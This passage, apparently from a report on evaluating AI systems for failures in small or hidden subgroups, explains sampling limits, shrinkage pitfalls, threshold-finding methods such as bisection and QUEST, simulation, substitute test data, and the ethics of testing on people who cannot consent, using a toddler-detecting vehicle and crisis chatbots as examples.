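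The right baseline may differ between groups even for the same decision. Without a speech recogniser, most people could type, but someone with severe aphasia may have no other way to enter text. A faulty recogniser could therefore be worse than typing for most users but still help that person. For a user in crisis, the alternative to a chatbot might be a friend, a helpline or nobody. OpenAI's published failure rates don't show which, because they measure only the chatbot's behaviour.

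A fair comparison must also include harm that doesn't start with a failure. Srivastava counts harm from intended behaviour and from misuse separately, because a system can pass every test and still hurt people. For example, a vehicle that correctly brakes for a child may be hit from behind. If such collisions happen more often than with human drivers, the comparison should include them.

Baselines are often harder to measure than the system's performance. Nobody records how often drivers fail to notice a child but don't hit them, while operators can count the detector's misses from recorded images. Comparing the detector's misses with drivers' collisions would make drivers look far safer than they are. Operators could instead compare injuries on similar streets with and without the vehicles, but serious injuries to toddlers are so rare that it might take years to detect a difference.

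## What a small test sample can and cannot show

To estimate expected harm, testers need each group's failure rate, which they usually have to get from a sample. Suppose the invented detector's threshold is 80 cm, so that it fails in 3.3% of encounters with toddlers and in 20% of those with toddlers shorter than 80 cm. A random test of 2,000 encounters would include about 40 toddlers, about six of them shorter than 80 cm. The chance that the test finds no failures among the 40 toddlers is 0.9674⁴⁰, or about 27%.

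### The rule of three

A clean result still rules out very high failure rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 40 toddlers, *p* is 7.2%. At any higher rate, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit *p* after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula because the rule is too rough for very small samples.

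| Toddlers tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Random encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 300 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |

To show that the detector fails toddlers no more often than everyone else, whose failure rate is 0.1%, testers would need to test about 3,000 toddlers without a failure. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of passing that test. A limit of 1% is more practical because it requires only about 300 toddlers without a failure. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this smaller test 74% of the time, while one with a threshold at 80 cm would pass about once in 20,000 tests.

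The formula assumes independent trials, and filming 30 toddlers 100 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 4,282 recordings of only 105 people, which others had used to test commercial speech recognisers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender together affected errors beyond their separate effects. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's recordings.

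### Seventy-one children at night

In the pedestrian study by Li and colleagues, the dataset filmed entirely at night contains 4,165 adults but only 68 children. The published night-time miss rates for children each match a whole number of misses out of 71, so three more children probably came from another dataset.

Faster RCNN missed 24 of the 71 children, or 33.8%, compared with 7.3% of adults. The 95% confidence interval for the children's rate runs from about 24% to 45%. This sample is enough to show that the detector misses children more often than adults at night, but the miss rate for children could be anywhere from about 3 to 6 times the rate for adults.

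The sample is too small to show whether darkness widens the gap. Averaged over eight detectors, the gap was three percentage points wider at night than by day, a difference within the sampling error. Eight detectors add less information than they seem to, because they all processed images of the same children.

A threshold inside the group would be harder to find. If one child in six were below it, the sample would include about 12 such children. Even a detector that found all 12 could have a true miss rate of 22% for children below the threshold.

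### Testing more toddlers on purpose

Testers can include a larger share of toddlers than they would find on the street, which statisticians call oversampling. If they test 1,000 toddlers and 1,000 other people with the threshold at 80 cm, they should expect about 33 failures with toddlers and one with the others. The margin of error on the toddlers' failure rate falls from about 5.5 percentage points in the random test to 1.1.

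The raw failure rate in this test is 1.7%, about ten times the true overall rate, because half of the people tested are toddlers. Reweighting corrects this. Each tested toddler stands for 20 of the year's 20,000 encounters with toddlers, and each other person stands for 980 of the remaining 980,000. With 33 failures among toddlers and 1 among everyone else, the estimate for the year is 33 × 20 + 1 × 980, or 1,640 failures in a million encounters. Because the test includes fewer people who aren't toddlers, this estimate is about 9% less precise than one from a random sample of 2,000.

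Reweighting requires testers to know each case's chance of selection. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated the bias that can result from ignoring these chances. They sampled from a collection of user-rated chatbot responses, drawing rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, and then estimated user satisfaction as if the sample were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

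Recruiting toddlers through nurseries could cause the same problem if few one-year-olds attend. Giving toddlers as a group the correct statistical weight doesn't make up for a shortage of short ones. Testers who record every child's height can also reweight by height, but only if they know the distribution of heights on the street and have tested some children from every part of it.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

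Testers sometimes can't recruit more people, and each group gets small quickly when they combine attributes. One dataset that Herlihy and colleagues used had 5,000 patients, including 620 women over 80, but only six of those women were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, gender and race had fewer than 25 patients.

A hierarchical model supplements a group's own results with results from other groups, which statisticians call borrowing strength. It assumes that the groups' true failure rates are scattered around a common average. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

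*w* × (the group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average rate), where *w* = *B* / (*B* + *V*)

*B* is the variance of the true rates between groups, and *V* is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. A group with a small sample has a large *V* and therefore a small *w*, so its estimate shrinks towards the average.

Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which replaces the common average with a prediction based on the group's attributes. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The model also includes a separate term for each combination, but a penalty keeps that term at zero unless the data clearly support it. With no penalty, the method returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose a penalty in between by checking predictions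 on held-back data.

In tests on the hospital data, this method's estimates were much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Simpler shrinkage formulas gave similarly accurate estimates. The researchers detected no difference between groups in the rate of missed cases, but they warn that the intervals were too wide to count this as evidence of equal performance.

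In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) model a system's scores instead of counting its failures. If 40 toddlers all score above the detector's cut-off, but the shorter ones only barely, their scores can reveal a problem before anyone observes a failure. The method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores. It was usually more accurate than raw rates for small groups, but Herlihy and colleagues found its confidence intervals too narrow.

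Later methods add information from outside the test:

- Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, combine results from several customers who use the same AI model. For a speech recogniser tested by age and sex, this made the estimates 2 to 3.5 times more accurate than raw rates.
- *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) also uses cases for which nobody has supplied the correct answer. In a test on hospital patients, it reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.
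- Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from 932 questions. Their method reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Pooling the groups achieved almost none of this on its own. Most of the gain came from knowing how many earlier models had answered each question correctly.

These figures average the error over many groups, so a method can score well and still be badly wrong about one unusual group. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes this point about shrinkage in general.

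### How borrowing can hide a threshold

Suppose a test includes 25 toddlers shorter than 80 cm, and the detector fails on four of them, or 16%. The rate for the other groups is 0.1%. The sampling variance *V* is 0.16 × 0.84 / 25, or about 0.0054. If the tester assumes that true failure rates differ between groups with a standard deviation of two percentage points, *B* is 0.0004 and *w* is about 0.07. The estimate for the short toddlers is then 0.07 × 16% + 0.93 × 0.1%, or 1.2%, although their true rate is 20%.

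| Assumed standard deviation between groups | Weight on the group's own result | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2 percentage points | 7% | 1.2% |
| 5 percentage points | 32% | 5.1% |

If the true rate were 1.2%, four or more failures among 25 toddlers would happen less than once in 4,000 tests. The formula still gives 1.2% because it assumes that the groups' true rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit when many groups are safe and one is dangerous. It also assumes that the sampling error follows a bell curve, which is only a crude approximation with four failures.

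The result also depends on how testers calculate *V*. Herlihy and colleagues estimate one variance from the whole test and divide it by each group's size. In a test of 2,000 people, this would give an estimate of about 13% for the short toddlers. If testers instead calculate *V* separately for each group, *V* is zero for any group with no failures, and the model's estimate of that group's failure rate is 0%, with no uncertainty.

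George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, describe a case in which shrinkage hid a danger. The website of Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, reported each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack, which was about 15% nationally. Small hospitals had too few patients for a reliable rate, so Medicare's model moved their rates towards the national average. The website therefore presented small hospitals as about as safe as others, although their death rates are typically higher even after allowing for how ill their patients are.

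No single small hospital had enough patients to show that its estimate was wrong. The error became obvious when researchers compared the total predicted deaths at all small hospitals with the total actual deaths. AI testers can do the same by comparing predicted and actual failures for short toddlers, totalled across every test site. George and colleagues propose shrinking each hospital's rate towards that of hospitals with similar numbers of patients. For the detector, this would mean shrinking the failure rate for short toddlers towards the rate for short toddlers in other cities instead of the rate for adults.

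Including height in the model doesn't solve the problem if the curve has the wrong shape. Suppose testers fit a straight line to the failure rates of a huge sample of toddlers. With the threshold at 80 cm, the line gives a failure rate of 8.7% for a child of 79 cm and 7.5% for one of 81 cm. The true rates are 20% and 0.1%. More data would only make the testers more confident in the wrong line. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that another method that relies on an assumed shape can also give precise but biased estimates.

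In simulations by Miller and colleagues, when attributes affected scores in combination, a model that considered them only separately was less accurate than the raw rates. They recommend checking how well a model predicts held-back scores in each group, and returning to the raw rates if a curve fitted to that group alone predicts them better. This check is useful for a group of several hundred, but a sample of six short toddlers is too small for it.

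Shrinkage can still help testers decide which group to investigate. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials of a drug that worked in every subgroup except one. Raw estimates ranked that subgroup worst of 25 in 51% of trials, and shrunken estimates did so in 63% to 67%. Raw estimates often picked out a small subgroup that had done badly by chance.

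But the shrunken estimates made the drug look more effective in that subgroup than it was. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 73% to 93% of trials. For the models with a prior that lets a few unusual groups avoid shrinkage, that figure was at most 81%. The ineffective subgroup made up 30% of the patients, so the simulation provides little evidence about a group as small as the toddlers.

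Intervals from hierarchical models can be misleading for a particular group. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) explains that they contain the true value at the stated rate over all groups taken together, but not necessarily for each one. Testers should therefore report the raw count beside the shrunken estimate, so that readers have reason to question an estimate of 1.2% when the count was 4 failures in 25.

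### Testing many groups at once

Checking more groups makes testers more likely to find a dangerous one, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose testers check 20 groups of 40 people each and flag any group with at least one failure. If the true failure rate is 0.1% in every group, they have a 55% chance of flagging at least one.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups, the level becomes 0.25%, so testers need two failures to flag a group of 40. The chance of at least one false alarm falls from 55% to 1.5%. But if the threshold is at 80 cm, the chance of flagging the toddlers also falls, from 73% to 38%.

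When an effect is large, correcting for multiple comparisons hardly matters. Li and colleagues made 32 comparisons between children and adults, and 30 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two.

When the evidence is weaker, the right rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that, before the test, testers expect one group in 20 to have a failure rate of 3.3% and the rest a rate of 0.1%. The second column below combines this expectation with the result for a group of 40. The third shows how much worse a missed threshold must be than a false alarm to justify flagging the group.

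| Failures among 40 people | Chance that the group has the higher rate | Flag if a missed threshold costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 69 false alarms |
| 1 | 33% | 2 false alarms |
| 2 | 94% | 0.06 false alarms |

After one failure, the Bonferroni rule would not flag a group that has a one in three chance of being dangerous. If a flag only means filming 300 more toddlers, a false alarm does little harm compared with the roughly 630 extra failures a year that a threshold at 80 cm causes, so following up would make sense after one failure, and perhaps after none. But one failure is weak grounds for withdrawing the detector from every street, if that is what a flag means.

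The follow-up should use toddlers who were not in the first sample. Testers choose a group for follow-up partly because it did badly in that sample, so its first result tends to exaggerate the problem. In simulations by Wolbers and colleagues, the 95% interval for the subgroup with the worst raw estimate contained the true effect only 81% of the time.

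## Locating a threshold along a known attribute

Testers who suspect that performance depends on height can choose which heights to test, using dummies, figures inserted into images, or footage of children they have measured, rather than wait for short toddlers to turn up in a random sample. Bisection is an efficient way to choose the heights. Starting with the range from 60 to 120 cm, testers try the middle height, 90 cm. The threshold is above 90 cm if the detector fails there and below it otherwise. Each test halves the range, so six tests narrow it from 60 cm to less than 1 cm.

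The table follows the search when the invented detector's threshold is 80 cm.

| Height tested | Expected failures in 20 trials | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | 0.02 | 60 to 90 cm |
| 75 cm | 4 | 75 to 90 cm |
| 82.5 cm | 0.02 | 75 to 82.5 cm |
| 78.8 cm | 4 | 78.8 to 82.5 cm |
| 80.6 cm | 0.02 | 78.8 to 80.6 cm |
| 79.7 cm | 4 | 79.7 to 80.6 cm |

One trial at each height is not enough, because the detector still finds 80% of the children below its threshold. The chance that it finds the child in all 20 of 20 trials below the threshold is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

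The search takes 120 trials. A random test would need about 6,300 encounters to include even 20 toddlers shorter than 80 cm, and it would locate the threshold only if someone had recorded their heights.

Testers can combine the result with the distribution of toddlers' heights to estimate the yearly harm. Near 80 cm, an error of half a centimetre in the threshold changes the estimate of 650 failures by about 60. The failure rate below the threshold is less certain than the threshold itself. Sixty of the trials used heights below 80 cm, and if the detector failed in 12 of them, the true rate could be from about 12% to 32%. More trials at one short height would narrow that range.

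### What can go wrong with bisection

Bisection never retests a height, so it cannot correct a misleading result. At 90 cm, the background failure rate of 0.1% gives a 2% chance of at least one failure in 20 trials, which would send the search upwards to end just above 90 cm. Twenty lucky successes at 75 cm would make it end just below 75 cm. This error is more dangerous because the developer would believe that the detector works for children between 75 and 80 cm. The chance of at least one error in the example is about 9%. Running 30 trials at each height and requiring two failures reduces it to about 3%, for a total of 180 trials. If the search ends right next to a height tested in an early step, testers should repeat that step.

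To count as independent, the trials also have to differ from one another in clothing, posture and background.

Twenty trials at each height are enough only if the detection rate drops sharply below the threshold. If the detector missed 5% of children below the threshold instead of 20%, it would still detect all 20 children in a test about 36% of the time. By the rule of three, testers would then need about 60 trials at each height.

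Bisection also assumes that the failure curve only falls as height increases. Suppose the detector also mistakes children between 98 and 102 cm tall for bollards. The search in the table would never test those heights. A coarse sweep every 5 cm from 60 to 120 cm takes 260 trials and would catch this fault, though it could miss a band narrower than 5 cm.

Finally, the testers assume that height is the right attribute. They can check this by placing an adult and a toddler at distances that make them equally tall in the image. If the detector finds the adult but misses the toddler, height in the image can't be the whole explanation, and body shape or posture must matter too.

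### Sloping curves, staircases and QUEST

Perception researchers have long had to locate thresholds from yes-or-no answers. They look for the faintest sound or light a person can detect, and they describe the chance of detection at each strength with a *psychometric function*. For an AI system's failures, a common form of it is

*q*(*x*) = *q*₀ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) Φ((*t* − *x*) / *w*)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, *q*₁ is the failure rate far below the threshold *t*, *q*₀ is the rate far above it, and *w* is the width of the drop. When *w* is close to zero, the curve is nearly a step. The detector whose scores fell gradually with height missed 16% of people at 95 cm and 50% at 90 cm, so its *t* is 90 cm and its *w* is 5 cm.

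A *staircase* finds a point on such a curve without first estimating its shape. The tester starts with a tall figure, then makes it 2 cm shorter after every success and 2 cm taller after every failure. The height soon hovers around 90 cm, where success and failure are equally likely.

A height at which the system misses half the children is of little use for safety. The tester can instead find the height with a failure rate of about 5% by moving to a shorter dummy only after 14 successes in a row, and to a taller one after any failure. The staircase then settles where 14 successes in a row are as likely as not, which corresponds to a failure rate of 4.8%. For this detector that is about 98 cm, or 8 cm above the middle of the drop. The choice of rule matters even more if the failure rate never reaches 50%. With the step-shaped detector, which misses only 20% of the shortest children, the simple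 staircase would keep moving to shorter dummies until none were left.

QUEST, a method that Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses Bayes' rule to estimate a threshold. The tester starts with a probability that the threshold lies at each height, tests at the most likely height, uses the result to update all the probabilities, and repeats.

Suppose a child of 90 cm walks in front of the step-shaped detector, and the tester considers it equally likely that the threshold is above or below 90 cm. The probability of a failure is 20% if the threshold is above 90 cm and 0.1% if it is below, so one failure makes "above" 200 times as likely as "below". The probability of a success is 80% or 99.9% respectively, so one success hardly changes the odds, and it takes about 24 successes to cancel one failure. Unlike bisection, QUEST can recover from a stray failure, because the tester can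 return to 90 cm and run more trials there.

The tester must assume a curve for how the failure rate varies with the attribute. If the background failure rate is 2%, one failure should change the odds by a factor of only 10. A tester who assumes 0.1% instead will be far too confident that the threshold is above 90 cm.

### Several attributes at once

A detector's height threshold probably also depends on light and distance. Testing 13 heights at 10 light levels and 8 distances, with 20 trials for each combination, would take 20,800 trials. Most would be wasted on combinations that are obviously safe or obviously dangerous.

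*Level-set estimation* concentrates the tests near the boundary between the two. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, give an algorithm that works with any quantity that testers can measure, such as the detector's score. The tester lists the combinations and picks a level, here the operating cut-off of 0.50. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

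1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model assumes that similar combinations have similar scores, and it gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every combination, including untested ones.
2. It narrows each combination's range to the part that agrees with all its earlier ranges.
3. It labels a combination "above" if the whole range is above the level and "below" if the whole range is below, with a small tolerance. Labels are final.
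4. For each remaining combination, it measures how far the range extends above the level and how far below. The smaller of these distances is the combination's *ambiguity*.
5. It tests the most ambiguous combination.

Suppose the range for a 95 cm child in daylight is 0.49 to 0.61 and the range for a 92 cm child at dusk is 0.42 to 0.60. The ambiguities are 0.01 and 0.08, so the algorithm tests the child at dusk next. It stops when every combination has a label.

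If the scores behave as the Gaussian process assumes, the algorithm guarantees that, with a probability the tester chooses, any combination it labels wrongly has a score within the tolerance of the level. Gotovos and colleagues tested it on algae measurements from Lake Zurich and on response times of internet servers. It did about as well as an older rule called the straddle, and both clearly beat a rule that always tests where uncertainty is greatest. Choosing 30 points at a time was only slightly less efficient than choosing one, so batches would suit testers who film many children in one session and analyse the footage afterwards. Taking the 30 most ambiguous points worked much worse, because many of them were close together. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to tests without a fixed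 list of points.

The calculations are harder when testers can see only whether the system failed, not its score. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for perception experiments in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. They also found that the straddle and similar rules spend too many trials at the edges of the range, such as the shortest child in the dimmest light. Rules that predict how a test would change the labels across the whole range chose points near the boundary instead and were more reliable.

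*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) explains that the standard methods rely on a quantity that changes continuously. A Gaussian process fitted to a very sharp drop tends to smooth it into a slope, which makes its position harder to pinpoint. Testers can avoid much of this problem by modelling scores, which often change gradually even when decisions don't, or by finishing with a bisection on height at each light level.

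### Rare failures in simulation

Some failures need a rare combination of circumstances. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a toddler stepping out from behind a parked car at dusk, and the detector fails in 10% of those encounters, this failure occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

In a simulator, testers can oversample the dangerous situation and reweight the results, a method called *importance sampling*. If a scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) on the street and *g*(*x*) in the simulator, each failure in that scenario counts as *p*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) failures. If the toddler at dusk appears in half of 1,000 runs, testers should see about 50 failures. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million runs for the same precision.

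The method is fragile if testers have guessed wrong about where the danger lies. Each failure in the other half of the runs counts as about two, so one unexpected failure there would raise the estimate from 0.001% to 0.2%.

In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls the surroundings, such as the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors. It earns a reward for making the system fail and loses some of it for every unlikely event it uses. It therefore learns to find the most plausible ways for the system to fail without the testers having to guess, though it doesn't estimate how often those failures happen. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier uses of both methods on autonomous vehicles and replaces part of the slow simulation with a surrogate, a faster approximate model.

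Scenarios in which a car is only just safe or unsafe may be more useful for locating a threshold than the most severe crash. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes a search based on tests of the Apollo driving software in an electric car on campus roads. The search rewards scenarios in which the car's distance to the nearest object is close to the distance it needs to stay safe. It gives extra reward for plausible scenarios and clearly observable responses.

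Simulated results are only useful if the system reacts to simulated people as it does to real ones, and few studies have examined this for pedestrians. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of studies on the difference between simulated and real tests, includes 40 studies of camera systems, only three of which concern the detection of pedestrians or other vulnerable road users.

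### A recogniser that needs high voices

Testers can learn a lot about a speech recogniser by changing one attribute. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 speech models can detect mispronounced sounds. One of them, BabAR, was trained only on young children's speech. When three adults read out scripted mispronunciations, it returned no output for 501 of 1,188 recordings (42%).

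The researchers took 80 of the silent cases and raised the pitch by seven semitones, or about 50%. BabAR then returned output for all but 8% of them. Because the words, speaker and microphone stayed the same, this is much better evidence that pitch matters than a comparison of different speakers would be. Some pitch-raising software also shifts the resonances of the voice, which are higher in children too, so the effect may not come from pitch alone.

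The experiment shows that there is a threshold but not where it lies, because the researchers report only one size of shift. Three more tests of each recording, chosen by bisection, would show to within a semitone how much higher the voice must be to restore output. The experiment also doesn't show that the restored output was correct. With only three speakers, the 42% is weak evidence about adults in general. Each speaker contributed 396 recordings, so the silent ones must have come from at least two speakers.

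### The 115 cm child in European car tests

Car safety tests already use figures of fixed heights. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, tests automatic braking with a standard child target. According to 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024), a manufacturer's data sheet, this target represents a seven-year-old and is 115.4 cm tall. The adult target is 180 cm tall.

Nearly every toddler in the invented example is shorter than the child target, so a car with a threshold of 110 cm could pass every test with that target and still fail with almost all the toddlers. The low-speed tests, which cover situations like a driveway, have the same gap. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, cars reverse towards a standing or walking child target and drive forwards towards a standing one. The protocol specifies the target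 by reference to a 2018 standard, and the July version, *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), still does.

Euro NCAP deliberately varies other attributes. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has sections on speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstructions and glare, but none on the size of the target. Euro NCAP also uses computer simulations of pedestrians to assess bonnets that pop up to cushion a pedestrian's head. Its *Pedestrian Human Model Certification* sets rules for checking that a simulated body moves and hits its head much as other such models do. Testers of automatic braking could also simulate pedestrians of any height.

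In August 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published a specification for smaller targets (ISO, 2025), representing a two-year-old 84.7 cm tall and an infant of 9 to 12 months who is 72.9 cm tall when standing. If the failure rate only falls as height increases, the infant target is the most informative, because a car that reliably detects it should also detect the 97% of toddlers in the example who are taller. Testing with the new targets as well as the old one would also show roughly where a threshold lies, but most children aged between two and seven would still fall in the gap between 85 and 115 cm.

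The specification is for tests at up to 30 km/h, mainly parking. It describes the two-year-old as able to run and quickly change position, but covers only stationary targets because current test procedures use no others. The target's radar and lidar properties need to be realistic only up to 10 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so the target may be a poor substitute for a toddler running into faster traffic. Companies can go beyond the specification in their own tests, as Cruise did with a child-sized dummy.

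### When a substitute is easier than the real thing

Dummies, actors and synthetic voices can make a system look better than it is. The fall detectors that found 99% of simulated falls and little more than a third of real ones are an extreme case. For speech, Shi and colleagues tested the same models on recordings of real children, adult actors and a synthetic adult voice. The children were aged three to seven and bilingual in Spanish and English. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a model gets credit only if it detects an error and identifies the sound the speaker made.

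| Model | Real children | Adult actors | Synthetic voice, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabAR | 59.5 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 58.3 | 71.7 | 66.9 |
| Azure Speech | 50.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 58.8 |

Of these four models, GPT-Audio-1.5 did best with the actors and worst with the children, so a school that chose a reading tutor by the actors' recordings would have picked the wrong model. The actors used their normal adult voices and made different errors from the children, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting. An actor imitating a child, or a recording with raised pitch, might come closer.

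Synthetic data can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Adding synthetic mispronunciations to the training data of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, raised its score with the actors from 78.1 to 90.1. A slightly larger set of synthetic recordings raised its score with the children only from 60.0 to 63.5.

A small sample of real cases is enough to check a substitute. If a sweep with dummies puts the threshold at 80 cm, testers can film 20 real children just below that height and 20 well above it. If the detector's scores for the children match its scores for dummies of the same height, the rest of the sweep becomes much more credible. If the children's scores are consistently lower, testers can at least estimate how far the threshold moves.

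### Simulated users for chatbots

A tester can instruct a language model to play a user and can then vary one feature at a time, such as the level of distress, which nobody can set in a real person. For example, the simulated user could describe the same situation in ten messages that range from an explicit suicide plan to a vague remark about being a burden. The tester would then look for the point at which the chatbot stops offering appropriate help. Distress has no natural unit of measurement, so clinicians would first have to rank the messages, and the position of the threshold would depend on their ranking.

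Age is easier to vary. Repeating Common Sense Media's searches from accounts registered to users of several ages, including adults, would show whether age makes any difference. But this would test only the age on the account. Real children also spell, phrase and misunderstand things differently, and they may never mention their age.

When the attribute is language, testers can translate one set of messages and rank the languages by their amount of training text. If performance rose steadily with the amount of text, bisection would need only six tests to locate the threshold among 64 languages. But performance may not rise steadily, because the chatbot could do better than expected in a language that has little training text but closely resembles one with a lot. Machine translation is also likely to be worst for the languages in which the chatbot is weakest, so native speakers should check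 the messages before testers attribute failures to the chatbot.

In the training experiment with a simulated therapist, changing only the description of a user's character changed the model's advice. This sensitivity makes simulated users a powerful test, but an unrealistic detail can also change the result. A model trained to write clearly and cooperatively may well play a user who explains the problem in full sentences and accepts the first suggestion, while a real person in a crisis might send three words and then nothing for an hour. If simulated users differ from real ones in this way, a sweep that relies on them would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

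Asking clinicians whether simulated conversations look real is a useful but weak check. It is more important that the chatbot fails as often in simulated conversations as in real ones. Testers could test this using a few hundred real transcripts from people who consented after they had recovered. They should compare failure rates separately for explicit and indirect messages, because a simulation could match the average rate while being wrong about the people who only hint.

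### Testing on people who cannot consent

Some uncertainty about real cases remains because removing it would be wrong. In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) suggest choosing the test with the highest expected value of information minus its cost and ethical harm. They warn that adding up the harm can hide who bears it. Two tests can do equal total harm when one spreads it over thousands of adults and the other places it on a few children.

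Controlled sweeps do well by this standard because they need few participants. Most sweeps can also avoid danger. For example, testers can film a toddler in a closed yard and run the detector on the footage later. A parent must consent, and testers should stop if the child is upset.

Gupta and colleagues point to medicine for guidance on harder cases. For example, its principles permit placebo trials when no proven treatment exists, or when patients risk no more than temporary discomfort or a delay in relief. A stricter rule would suit AI tests on people who may be unable to consent, such as toddlers, people with dementia and people in crisis. It would allow a test only if researchers cannot answer the question with a substitute and participants risk no more than brief discomfort. That would rule out exposing people in crisis to a chatbot that might respond badly just to see where it fails.

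Protecting participants can make the results less accurate. ISO recommends measuring the radar reflections of older children instead of toddlers and scaling the measurements down, so the toddler target's radar properties are partly extrapolated. In *PEDBench*, an ethics board approved the recordings of children, and the consent form allowed tests of commercial products but not publication. Shi and colleagues will therefore release only the acted and synthetic recordings, which gave misleading rankings. They plan to keep the children's recordings as a private test set on which other developers could have their models scored. They couldn't test commercial models on an older collection of children's speech because its licence forbids sending the recordings to other companies.

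Substitutes can also shift harm onto the testers. People who write or grade conversations about suicide have to read disturbing material for hours, and Gupta and colleagues note that developers easily overlook this harm when they expect a test to make the product safer.

The hardest disagreement is about experiments on users. In January 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of more than 600,000 people without their knowledge to study the effect on their emotions. Critics objected that it had deliberately made some people's feeds more negative. Defenders replied that people often condemn a comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. The defenders have a point about chatbots, since a company that releases an untested update to all its users exposes far more people in crisis than a trial would. That is a reason to test the update before releasing it, but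 it doesn't justify enrolling people in crisis without their knowledge when simulated users and old transcripts could reveal the worst failures first.

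## Finding vulnerable groups that nobody has labelled

Testers can check a system across a range of heights only if they suspect that height matters. Often nobody knows in advance whom a system will fail, and the records contain no label that identifies those people. In this problem, called hidden stratification, a category such as "collapsed lung" or "pedestrian" includes several kinds of case, and the system does badly on one of them.

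### Three ways to search

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways of finding such groups in medical images. In *schema completion*, experts list the kinds of case they can think of and label the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those classed as cervical, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but more than half of the dozen or so that the detector missed. However, experts can leave a group off the list, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

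In *error auditing*, a person looks through the system's wrong answers for a pattern. A radiologist doing this noticed that patients without a chest drain kept appearing among the cases the collapsed-lung detector missed. After relabelling the test images, the researchers found that 90% of the detector's alerts were correct for patients with a drain and 60% for those without. An audit needs no list of groups, but it depends on the auditor noticing a pattern, and a rare group may account for only one or two of the errors.

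In the third approach, a program does the first sorting. The researchers grouped the collapsed-lung images by how similarly the model represented them, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Only 17% of the images in the first group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the second, so a person comparing the groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same program failed on X-rays of arms and legs. The model for those X-rays did much better on images with metal implants, but implants were about equally common in the two groups (29% and 26%).

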